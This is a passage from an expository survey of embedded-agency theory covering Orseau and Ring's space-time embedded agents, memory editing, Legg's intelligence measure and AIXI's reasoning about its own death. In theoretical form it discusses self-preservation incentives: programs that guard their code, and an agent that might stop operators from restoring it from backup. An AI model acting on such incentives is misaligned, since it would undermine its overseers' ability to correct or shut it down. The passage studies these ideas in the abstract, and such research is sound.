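Actions make the problem circular. To predict what it will do next, the agent must simulate itself with its next memory, but that later self won't know what came before and must infer it by simulating the agent in every earlier state it might have been in. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all possible sequences of past actions, giving equal weight to sequences of the same length. The agent therefore treats its past actions as uniformly random and ignores what it knows about its policy.

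Orseau and Ring compare the static environment, in which the memory has always been the same, with a "copycat" environment, whose output faithfully records the agent's actions. If the memory is a random string of L zeros and ones, each environment contributes about 2⁻ᴸ to the memory's probability, but the copycat's contribution is also multiplied by γ_L and by its prior weight. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ and a memory of 20 actions, the copycat gets at most about a millionth of the static environment's weight, ignoring constant factors. An agent that uses this rule would therefore hardly ever believe that a long, varied memory was accurate.

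This extreme distrust comes from the choice of γ, not from any evidence of tampering. Orseau and Ring mention an alternative that penalises late steps much less, γₜ = 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. But they have no argument that any particular choice is correct, and they suggest there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

### Rolled-back and edited memories

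Restoring an agent's memory from an earlier copy is a simpler version of the trick in Theorem 2. Every entry in the copy is genuine, so the agent finds nothing wrong with its recorded actions, and only a clock or another trace of the missing time could reveal the change. Altering a memory takes more care, because the agent can detect a changed observation that should have led to different actions later. The editor must either make a change that would not have affected those actions or rewrite them to match.

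An agent's policy takes only its memory as input. If an edited memory is identical to one that could have been genuine, the agent must act as it would on the genuine one, or with the same probabilities if it acts at random. It cannot resist, report or reverse the change afterwards, however intelligent it is and whatever its goal, though it might be able to act beforehand if it expects the change. An agent may not react even to a forgery that it could prove, because Theorem 1 covers what an agent could work out, while the agents in these models just plan with the memory they have. If the environment could also change the code, the proof would fail, because the agent's earlier self might have followed a different policy.

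Present-day robots depend on their records in a similar way. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports that replacing robots' stored histories with ones from an opposite task shifted their behaviour towards the wrong target.

Orseau told MIRI that robots may also suffer amnesia by accident, for instance after a collision. People may also have good reasons to edit an agent's memories. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that users should have complete control over what an AI agent remembers, including the power to delete episodes they do not want it to use when planning.

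*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a way to make it harder to change an agent's memory undetected. The agent keeps secret keys in a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor modify, and uses them to compute an authentication code for the contents of its larger, vulnerable memory. Anyone who edits the contents without the keys cannot produce a matching code. An old copy restored together with its old code would still match, though, so the secure memory would also need to hold a counter or the latest code to detect a rollback. The agent also has a new reason to defend the secure memory, since it can trust the rest of its memory only while that part is safe.

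## Agents computed by their environment

An agent with a secure memory can still lose the computer it runs on. The models so far leave out this danger because an external oracle runs the agent's program instantly, whatever happens in the world. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove the oracle. They combine Shane Legg's and Stuart Russell's definitions of a good agent, move the agent's code and memory into the environment, and then let the environment do the agent's computing.

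### Legg's measure of intelligence

Hutter defined a single ideal agent, AIXI. Legg turned the definition around to give every agent a score, with AIXI at the top. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) presents the formula

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight. The sum covers all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Because of this cap, the formula needs no horizon function.

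A program that earns the full reward of 1 in one 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. A program that earns only 0.5 in one 5-bit environment scores 0.5/32, or about 0.016. *Universal Intelligence* therefore ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. The learner can exploit simple regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

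The measure ignores how much time and memory an agent uses, which is why AIXI can come first although no computer could run it.

### Russell's bounded optimality

Russell's 1995 definition of bounded optimality considers only the policies that a given computer can run. At each step of the interaction, the computer runs the policy for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds. If the policy has not produced an action by then, the computer outputs a default action and continues the unfinished computation at the next step. The best of these policies is the one with the highest average utility over a weighted set of environments.

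The best program for an agent depends on the machine that runs it as well as on the task. Suppose the default action is worth 0.2 per step. A careful planner needs three steps to find an action worth 1, while a quick rule finds an action worth 0.6 in one step. The planner averages (0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/3, or about 0.47, so the quick rule is better. On a computer three times as fast, the planner would find its action in one step and average 1, so the planner would be better.

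### Combining the two definitions

Orseau and Ring take the wide range of environments from Legg and the limits on computation from Russell, and they also let the agent rewrite itself. At each step, the policy πₜ receives the latest observation and outputs an action together with the policy πₜ₊₁ that will run next. It can use at most t̃ computation steps and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. If it exceeds either limit, default values replace its output. The policy does not receive the earlier history, so it has to store any information needed later in the next policy.

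The value of a policy after history h is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) · Σ ρ(o′ | ha) · [γₜ · u(hao′) + V(πₜ₊₁, hao′)]

The first sum is over every pair of an action a and a next policy that πₜ might output after the latest observation o. The second is over the observations o′ that might follow. The best agent is the initial policy π₁ with the highest value among those that stay within the two limits.

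Like the corrected rule for agents that can rewrite themselves, this formula contains no maximum over actions. A good first program must therefore choose good actions and good successors within its limits.

Orseau and Ring remark that the definition is uncomputable but the agent it defines is computable. Only finitely many programs fit into l̃ bits, so one of them has the highest value, and any computer that meets the specification could run it. The difficulty is finding that program.

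### The space-embedded agent

The combined agent still has private memory. In the next definition, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can change both, while the oracle continues to run the code. Orseau and Ring temporarily drop the time and memory limits.

At first, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a proposed next policy π′, and the environment returns an ordinary observation and the actual next policy. Orseau and Ring then simplify this exchange in three steps:

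- They drop the separate actions and observations, because the environment can read the agent's memory and write to it directly. A heating robot does not need a channel for the reading "14 °C" if the environment can put those bits in its memory.
- They treat everything the environment returns as the agent's next policy, since its code and its data are both bits in the same block of memory.
- They treat everything the agent outputs as a proposed policy. The robot's command to turn on the heater becomes a pattern of bits in the block, and the environment responds to it.

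The result is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | hπₜπ′ₜ) · [γₜ · u(hπₜπ′ₜπₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, hπₜπ′ₜ)]

where h now records the earlier contents of the block. In each cycle, the oracle runs πₜ to produce the proposal π′ₜ, and the environment turns the proposal into πₜ₊₁, which may be very different.

A space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own program, such as engineers giving it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring claim that neither AIXI nor Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can do this.

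### Why no reward-seeking agent is best everywhere

Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, some environment always gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. π's average reward there stays at 0 however long it spends learning.

This environment only has to compare the agent's code with a stored copy. It can keep a record of the code the agent started with, so π cannot escape by rewriting itself.

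π's reward does not depend on how well it acts. A copy of π with one extra comment in its code would behave identically and receive a reward of 1 at every step. In the dualist model, by contrast, programs that act identically receive the same rewards.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies a milder case, in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other situations. It proves that two agents that act identically in every situation they reach can still receive different rewards if they would act differently in a situation that neither ever reaches.

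One example from Alexander and colleagues uses a button that is present a quarter of the time. When the button is present, the agent receives 1 for pressing it and −1 for leaving it alone. When there is no button, the environment simulates the agent to check whether it would have pressed one, and gives it −1 if so and 1 if not. An agent that always presses averages −0.5 per step, and one that never presses averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their averages ranged from about −0.24 to −0.50. Each press brought an immediate reward, and nothing in the algorithms' observations connected the later penalties with their tendency to press.

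Orseau and Ring's remark rules out an agent that does at least as well as its rivals in every environment, but an agent could still have the best average. An environment that singles out π must contain a description of π, so it is about as complex as π. If the shortest description of π has 1,000 bits, Legg's weighting gives this environment a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it hardly affects the score.

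That reassurance depends on a reasonable choice of the reference machine, the universal computer whose programs determine how complex each environment is. Alexander and colleagues show that a contrived reference machine can put almost all the weight on a single environment, so that whichever of two agents does better there scores higher overall.

### The space-time-embedded agent

The oracle gives the space-embedded agent unlimited computing power, which no real environment could supply. To remove the oracle, Orseau and Ring replace πₜ(π′ₜ) in the previous formula, the probability that the oracle outputs π′ₜ when running πₜ, with ρ′(π′ₜ | hπₜ), the probability that the environment produces π′ₜ when the block contains πₜ.

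The environment now carries out both halves of the cycle, first computing the agent's proposal and then responding to it. Orseau and Ring merge the two halves into one transition, from one state of the block to the next. With π₁:ₜ for the sequence of states up to step t, the final definition is

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l̃ bits

V(π₁:ₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁:ₜ) · [γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁:ₜ₊₁) + V(π₁:ₜ₊₁)]

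where the sum covers every possible next state. In the plainer restatement by Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, the optimal first program is the one that maximises expected total discounted utility, given that the environment starts with that program in place.

The time limit t̃ is gone because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The world changes while a slow program is still running. The agent may be able to change how fast it runs, for example by building itself a better computer.

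Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a box that contains ten prizes. An agent can easily take one prize, or it can take all ten by reversing a hash, which requires a great deal of computation. A thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent's computing gives off too much heat. Soares points out that Legg's measure is ill-defined in situations like this, because the agent affects its environment through heat as well as through its chosen actions.

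The space-time-embedded formula can represent this box because ρ can include the heat that each program produces. A program that overheats while trying to reverse the hash gets nothing, and a program that immediately takes one prize gets 1. If the programmers had already reversed the hash on another computer, and the answer fitted within the length limit, they could store it in the first program, which could then take all ten prizes without overheating.

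Removing the oracle also avoids a problem with incomputable agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute or at least approximate in a certain way, and an environment containing another AIXI is not one of them. AIXI's guarantees therefore do not apply when it interacts with another AIXI. This situation cannot arise in a computable environment that also computes its agents, because every agent there is computable.

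The one remaining limit is l̃, the length of the first program. Orseau and Ring explain that without it the optimal program might be infinitely long, since nothing is yet known about the environment and extra code could always prepare the agent for one more possibility. They interpret l̃ as the number of bits programmers are willing to use. The limit applies only to the first step, and the agent can grow afterwards if the environment has room. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that a finite environment would make this limit unnecessary.

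### A two-bit agent

A small example shows how the formula chooses a program. The agent's block has two bits, a "heart" and a "guard". The utility is 1 when the heart is 1 and 0 otherwise, and steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a weight of 1/3. Once the heart becomes 0, it stays 0.

If the guard is 0, a particle has a 1/2 probability of clearing the heart between steps 2 and 3. If the guard is 1, it stops the particle, but operating it strains the heart, which then has a 10% chance of failing at every step. The programmers can choose among four first programs.

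| First program | Chance that the heart is 1 at step 2 | At step 3 | At step 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart 1, guard 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Heart 1, guard 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | **0.813** |
| Heart 0, guard 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Working the recursive formula backwards from step 4 gives the same result for the guarded program. With the heart intact at step 3, the remaining value is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. At step 2 it is 0.9 × (1/3 + 0.3) = 0.57, and at the start it is 0.9 × (1/3 + 0.57), or about 0.813.

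The best program protects its heart, although its two bits contain no utility function, weights or prediction about particles. The utility function exists only in the calculation that selected the program. Unlike a survival agent, which guards its code because it calculates that doing so will keep its utility high, this program calculates nothing. Orseau and Ring make the same point about their definition in general.

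Changing any part of the definition can change the choice. If only step 2 counted, the unguarded program would be worth 1 and the guarded one 0.9. If the particle arrived with a probability below about 28%, the guard would lower the program's value. If the limit were one bit, with the guard fixed at 0, the best available value would be 0.667.

Orseau and Ring describe a larger version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of l̃ cells, surrounded by any pattern. One part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 as long as that pattern survives. Gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, can reach and destroy the heart. A fixed barrier might protect it from gliders coming from one direction. If they come from many directions or the danger changes, the best program may have to learn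 about its surroundings and react to them, provided l̃ is large enough to hold such a program.

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" also describes the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which contains the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, with no special connection between agent and environment. It may spend a million operations on the agent's tape before changing anything else, or it may overwrite the tape immediately. A second agent would just be a pattern on another tape.

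### Whose choice it is

The final formula maximises only once, over first programs. Once the first program is chosen, the environment computes everything, including whatever the agent appears to decide. Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. But they add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions.

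Programmers can still use the formula despite this qualification, just as a chess player can look for the best move while believing that physics determines which move he will find. But because the programmers are part of the environment, nothing in the model performs the maximisation. The formula is a standard for judging first programs, and whoever applies it has limited time and knowledge.

Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent faces a similar choice when it decides what its next version should be. AIXI assumes that its later versions will maximise expected utility. An agent using Orseau and Ring's framework would treat its later versions as an ordinary part of the environment and need reasons to think they will behave well. It could then compare a completely new design with leaving its code unchanged, using the same reasoning for both.

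Such an agent has to reason about itself, and even its calculations change the environment it is reasoning about. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by evaluating programs from the outside. The program with the highest value may or may not reason about itself, depending on whether that is useful in its environment. This works as a definition, but it doesn't help an agent inside the environment make the choice.

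### Who the agent is and where it ends

In the dualist model, the agent is whatever produces the actions. In the final formula, only π₁, the l̃ bits that the programmers write, has a definite boundary. Orseau and Ring point out that this boundary may blur or disappear as soon as the program starts interacting with the rest of the world. The later states in the formula are then best understood as the part of the environment that the utility function scores, which could even be the entire environment.

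"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" leaves open whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or its horizon function, and what it means for an agent to live or die. Each answer has awkward consequences. If the agent is its initial program, learning a single bit ends it, because it stores what it learns in the same block as its code. The survival agent applied this strict standard to its code, but its memory was separate.

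If the utility function defines the agent, whether the agent survives can depend on small details of that function. Suppose the environment copies the heart to another place and then erases the original. The agent dies if the utility function scores the original cell, but survives if it scores the pattern wherever it appears. Orseau and Ring also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid. The formula can still rank first programs by this count, but what is being scored no longer resembles an agent.

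The horizon function only determines which steps count toward the score. The two-bit agent receives no score after step 4, but its heart may stay at 1 for much longer.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define the boundary between agent and environment more precisely, for environments in which each part depends only on its neighbours. Their agent is an automaton with input, output and internal cells, all of which the environment simulates. They prove that if the outside can influence the internal cells only through the input cells over a given number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent in a partially observable environment, so the dualist picture is accurate for some embedded agents.

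The boundary grows quickly with the number of steps. In the Game of Life, the next state of a three-by-three square of cells depends on the square itself and the 16 cells around it. Its state two steps ahead depends on 40 surrounding cells, and its state ten steps ahead on 520. This definition also identifies the agent with a fixed set of cells, so those cells are still the automaton after a glider, which counts as an input, destroys the heart. A heart that drifts to other cells is no longer part of the automaton.

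Orseau gave MIRI the example of an artificial general intelligence that copies itself and splits into parts running on many computers and robots. No fixed boundary fits such an agent well, and he asked how anyone could identify it as a single entity. The question may not matter for engineering, because the programmers can decide which outcomes they want, choose a utility function that scores them, and compare first programs without deciding which machines belong to the agent.

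*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises the standard model for assuming that the agent is clearly distinct from its environment, and observes that intelligent agents do not appear ready-made. Orseau and Ring's framework can at least express the question of where agents come from. They ask, but do not answer, which environments were most likely to produce a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent.

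### Is the definition too general?

Any block of bits counts as an agent in this framework, including one that represents a stone. Orseau told MIRI that some people worry the framework loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He replied that the traditional framework also includes stones, as agents that ignore their inputs and always output the same value, and that the real world is equally general.

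He is right that a definition can include stones and still be useful, as long as it ranks them sensibly. Legg's measure gives a stone a low score because it tests every agent in a vast range of environments, many of which reward adapting. The space-time-embedded formula uses a single utility function, and a stone may score very well on it. If the two-bit agent's programmers could replace it with a solid object whose heart stayed at 1 with 99% probability per step, the object would be worth about 0.98, more than the guarded program.

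The formula therefore measures how well a first program serves a given purpose in a given world. It measures intelligence only if serving that purpose in that world requires an intelligent program. Orseau and Ring call it a measure of intelligence, but also say it represents the goal of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. The second description fits better, since those people presumably want something done that requires intelligence.

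### Computing the answer

Legg's measure is uncomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Orseau and Ring's definition is uncomputable too if ρ is a universal prior. Even with a computable ρ, trying every program would be hopeless, because there are about 10³⁰¹ 1,000-bit programs.

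This is a weak objection to a definition, since people can often recognise an improvement without finding the optimum. The programmers of the two-bit agent could discover that adding a guard helps without knowing that the result is the best possible program, but only because they knew how likely the particle was to arrive.

That knowledge is part of ρ, and nobody has a complete ρ. Orseau and Ring equate ρ with the universe we live in and admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest thinking of it as a universal prior that people have biased with all their relevant knowledge, including the fact that our universe allows intelligent agents to persist, partly because their skulls protect them.

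Soares objects that the definition needs a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so it does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* praises the framework for making so few assumptions that it can describe any way of embedding an agent, but similarly points out that it has no rule for learning ρ from observations. The book instead proposes an agent that learns a model of itself, including how extra computing resources would affect the value it achieves.

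This is the most serious objection, because ρ contains almost everything that makes the problem difficult. It must specify how the hardware runs the program, what can damage it, and how the people around it will react. In the two-bit example, two invented probabilities determined the answer. Two groups of programmers who agreed on the formula and on what they want could still choose opposite programs if they chose different ρ, although this does not show that the formula is wrong.

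A better theory of induction from inside the world would have to answer questions that Orseau and Ring can leave out. For instance, Soares asks what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" a given algorithm, since most Turing machines do not contain it. Orseau and Ring need no general answer because the programmers know which block of memory they are writing to. An agent trying to work out where it is in the universe does not start with that knowledge.

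### Few theorems

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* contains definitions and arguments but no theorems. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework could be a step backward from Russell's for narrow applications. They say it hides the cycle of actions and observations, which makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about. To people who find the framework too difficult to use, Orseau replies, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." He says the aim was to come closer to reality, not to make theorems easy to prove.

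Later work suggests that the lack of assumptions is also to blame. Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the environment can simulate any algorithm and that the same local rule applies everywhere in it. These assumptions are enough to prove that every embedded agent has a finite capacity, limited by the size of its internal state, and cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. They also study an agent whose objective is to behave in ways that become predictable only through continued learning, and prove that if this agent ever stops learning, it does worse than it could. They note that Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent with limited capacity should learn.

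Fallenstein and Soares also add structure by considering an agent that makes one observation and takes one action, with some probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down before the next observation. They show when the agent can justify small changes to itself, given further assumptions about what it can prove. These assumptions make the models less general than Orseau and Ring's, but they allow conclusions about particular kinds of agent that do not follow from the 2012 formula alone.

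## What an agent can believe about its own end

The two-bit agent protected its heart without any beliefs, because its programmers had done the reasoning in advance. An agent that does its own planning can deliberately avoid destruction only if it considers destruction a possible future. AIXI's probabilities can already represent one kind of ending, although its definition places it outside the world and so seems to prevent it from considering its own destruction.

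### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program can stop producing output, either because it halts or because it runs forever without printing anything more. No algorithm can identify every program that will do this, because that would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. AIXI's prior therefore has to include these programs, which makes it a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1.

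Suppose that, of the programs that still fit the history, 60% by weight predict a 0, 30% predict a 1, and 10% never print anything again. The predictions sum to 0.9. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step:

L(ha) = 1 − Σₒ ρ(o | ha)

They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. Without new observations the agent cannot act, because its policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with an observation.

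Martin and colleagues compare this with a second definition, in which a dead agent is in a state it can never leave and receives the same observation and reward forever. Any environment with missing probability has a counterpart that assigns that probability to a special "death" observation, which then repeats forever. If the reward for being dead is 0, every policy has the same value in both environments, because the extra steps add only zeros to the total. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although that number appears nowhere in its definition. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it, let alone in a form its designers could recognise.

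### Shifting the rewards

Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change what an agent prefers here, although it normally does not. The subtraction affects only the steps at which the agent is alive, while death remains worth 0.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns an average reward of 0.5 per step in a safe job. Its future is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so it prefers living to dying. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the average falls to −0.5 per step and its future is worth −5, so it prefers to die. The table adds a dangerous job with an original reward of 0.9 per step and a 10% risk of death before each reward.

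| Change to every reward | Safe job | Dangerous job | Immediate death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **5** | 4.26 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.4 | 1 | **2.37** | 0 |
| Subtract 1 | −5 | −0.47 | **0** |

So a small shift can make the agent reckless well before it makes death attractive. The effect disappears if the designers represent death as an explicit state and shift its reward too. Subtracting 1 then makes death worth −10, and the agent takes the safe job, as it did originally.

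Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for the informed version of AIXI. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and an action that leads to certain immediate death is available, the agent always takes one. The second result requires strictly negative rewards. If rewards range from −1 to 0 inclusive, a perfect delusion box would provide a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death, so the agent would be indifferent between them.

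The same reasoning shows why the sign of the knowledge-seeking agent's utility matters. If the utility is −ρ(h), every future in which the agent still has something to learn is worth less than 0, so the agent values an end to its observations as highly as complete knowledge. If the utility is 1 − ρ(h), the end of observations is the worst outcome.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that prefers death would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, and its designers would not need to specify any forbidden behaviour. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a significant design problem. The agent also wants its observations to end permanently, so if it expects its operators to restore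 it from a backup, it has a motive to stop them first.

### Why survival makes the agent more confident

The agent's estimate of its risk of death can be badly wrong, because it only ever observes its own survival. Suppose its true environment carries a 10% risk of death per step, and the agent gives equal probability to this environment and an otherwise identical safe one. It therefore starts by estimating the risk at 5%. Surviving a step is certain in the safe environment and 90% likely in the dangerous one, so each step the agent survives makes the safe one look more probable. Its estimate falls to 2.6% after 10 steps and 0.05% after 50, although the true risk is still 10%.

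Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever the agent observes, its belief in the dangerous environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death from the actions it takes approaches 0. This result matters less when the risk is constant, since an agent with a 10% risk at every step will almost certainly die long before its estimate gets close to 0.

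An agent can still learn about danger from what happens to others. Suppose it has seen a gas destroy other robots, and its simplest hypothesis is that each exposure has a 10% chance of destroying any robot, including itself. A hypothesis that exempts this one robot might take 20 more bits to describe, which gives it about a millionth of the weight. The agent would have to survive 132 exposures before it considered the exemption more likely. If the danger is real, it has only about one chance in a million of surviving long enough to make that mistake.

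The agent may also keep believing in dangers it avoids. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other takes the agent over a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless. It can become certain that it will live forever while still believing that it would die if it acted differently.

### Overwritten code is a different ending

Missing probability represents only an end to observations. If the environment replaces the agent's code with a simpleton's, observations keep arriving and the simpleton keeps producing actions, so no probability is missing.

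Suppose a robot running AIXI earns 0.5 per step, again with a discount factor of 0.9, and can get a single reward of 1 by touching a cable. If AIXI knows that touching the cable will end its observations, it values touching it at 1 and continuing its ordinary work at 5, so it leaves the cable alone. Now suppose that touching the cable instead overwrites AIXI's program with a simpleton that earns nothing. Touching it is still worth only 1, but AIXI's planning rule assumes AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. AIXI therefore values touching the cable at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and touches it. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent makes the same mistake.

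AIXI has hypotheses that could prevent the mistake. In some of them, the agent's output stops affecting the environment after a certain event, and another computable program acts in its place. But until the robot touches the cable, these hypotheses make the same predictions as simpler ones in which the agent's output still matters afterwards. Once the robot touches it, AIXI is no longer running and cannot learn from the result.

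### Can AIXI find itself in the world?

If AIXI knew that a particular computer was running its program, it would not need to learn about the cable by touching it. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI has a more fundamental problem than its need for infinite computing power. He writes the argument as a dialogue between Xia, who defends AIXI, and Rob B, who combines Bensinger's arguments with those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bensinger counts "immortalism" among three indirect signs that AIXI is a dualist.

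AIXI's hypotheses may include an accurate physical model of a room containing a computer that runs an approximation of AIXI. But every hypothesis takes the agent's actions as inputs from outside, so nothing that happens to the modelled computer changes how AIXI expects to choose. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of difficulty as a problem of embedded world-models, which are models of a world that contains the agent.

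Whether AIXI expects its observations to end when an anvil hits the computer depends on where its model takes those observations from. If the model takes them from a register inside the computer, they end at the impact. If it takes them from the camera's cable, they may continue. Both models fit everything AIXI has seen so far, so its expectation depends on its prior, which may favour the wrong model.

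Orseau's partial reply, in his interview with MIRI, is that even a dualist agent can predict the loss of its sensors and limbs. It can learn about such losses safely, for example by covering one camera or jamming one wheel. AIXI's hypotheses predict its observations but not its actions, so they can account for damage to a sensor, which changes the observations, but not for damage to the computer that changes only the actions.

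Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example of the second kind, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose work in a radioactive room earns a reward of 1 if the robot acts correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and radiation makes it act wrongly half the time. Work elsewhere earns 0.6. The robot's record contains the actions it performed, and in that record correct actions always earn 1. AIXI therefore expects a reward of 1 in the radioactive room and goes in, although its average reward there is only 0.5.

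Wyeth considers this a better test than Soares's box of heat-sensitive prizes. With experience, an AIXI approximation that controls what its hardware computes can learn that some computations are followed by heat and lost prizes. It can't learn that overheating will change its decisions, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

Wyeth calls one possible repair "hardened AIXI". At every step, this agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen and treats any difference from what the robot did as a fact about the environment. The cleaning robot would then learn that choosing the correct action in a radioactive room works only half the time.

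### When the agent predicts its own actions

A more obvious repair is to make the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's weights to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if a single process produced both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the process that chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their environment, the reward copies the action, 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to 0 as the run grows. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed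 positive number, which is about a thousandth if the copying rule takes 10 bits to describe.

Joint AIXI is vulnerable because a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting actions well, even if it predicts rewards badly. Suppose one hypothesis gives each action the agent takes a probability of 0.9 and each correct reward only 0.6, while a second gives them 0.5 and 1. The first assigns each step a probability of 0.54 and the second 0.5, so after 100 steps the first's weight relative to the second has grown by a factor of about 2,200. A third hypothesis could combine the first's action predictions with the second's reward predictions and soon overtake both. This correction can fail when no program can compute the actions, as in Wyeth and Hutter's proof.

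These results show that trying to predict itself can spoil an agent's predictions of a very simple world. They don't prove that joint AIXI fails, because nobody knows whether its own choices would ever produce such a sequence. They also don't concern damage to the agent's hardware.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that if joint AIXI rescales its predictions so that they always sum to 1, it eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance, though the question is open. But rescaling removes the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's probability of death. Under that interpretation, the rescaled agent gives its own death a probability of 0 at every step, unless its designers add a death observation.

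### Reflective oracles and evidential decisions

Joint AIXI's trouble starts with its hypotheses, which cannot describe the agent itself. A reflective oracle removes that limitation. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of machines, including machines that consult it. The external oracle in the earlier models is different because it runs the agent's code.

This seems to lead to a paradox. A machine could query an oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output the opposite of what the answer implies. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. Each output then has probability exactly 1/2, a borderline case in which the rules permit either answer.

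A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can be one of the machines that its own hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because an algorithm can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. They think its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

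In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines reflective oracles with evidential decision theory, which values an action by what one would expect to happen on learning that one had taken it. His agent predicts actions and observations together, and chooses by

next action = argmaxₐ E[discounted future reward | ha]

The agent selects only its next action and predicts everything after that, including its own later behaviour. After some visits to the radioactive rooms, it predicts that it will act wrongly there half the time, so it values those rooms at 0.5 and works elsewhere for 0.6.

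Wyeth's argument that this works in general makes two assumptions. The environment, the agent's policy and whatever corrupts its actions must all be computable with the help of the oracle, and the corruption must leave every action a fixed minimum chance of occurring. The agent's estimates then converge to the true values, and in the limit it chooses nearly optimal actions. Wyeth admits that the second assumption builds in exploration, since it makes the agent try every action from time to time.

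Wyeth describes two weaknesses of the agent. If something always swaps two of its actions, it keeps selecting the one it wants and getting the other, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to compensate. It may also distrust itself without good reason. In Wyeth's example, an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island but is not certain it will swim once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming, it stays, and so never discovers that it would have swum. An agent that planned all its future actions would jump in at once, but it would also keep entering the radioactive rooms.

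Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own later choices acts almost optimally. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not normally take. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair it, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

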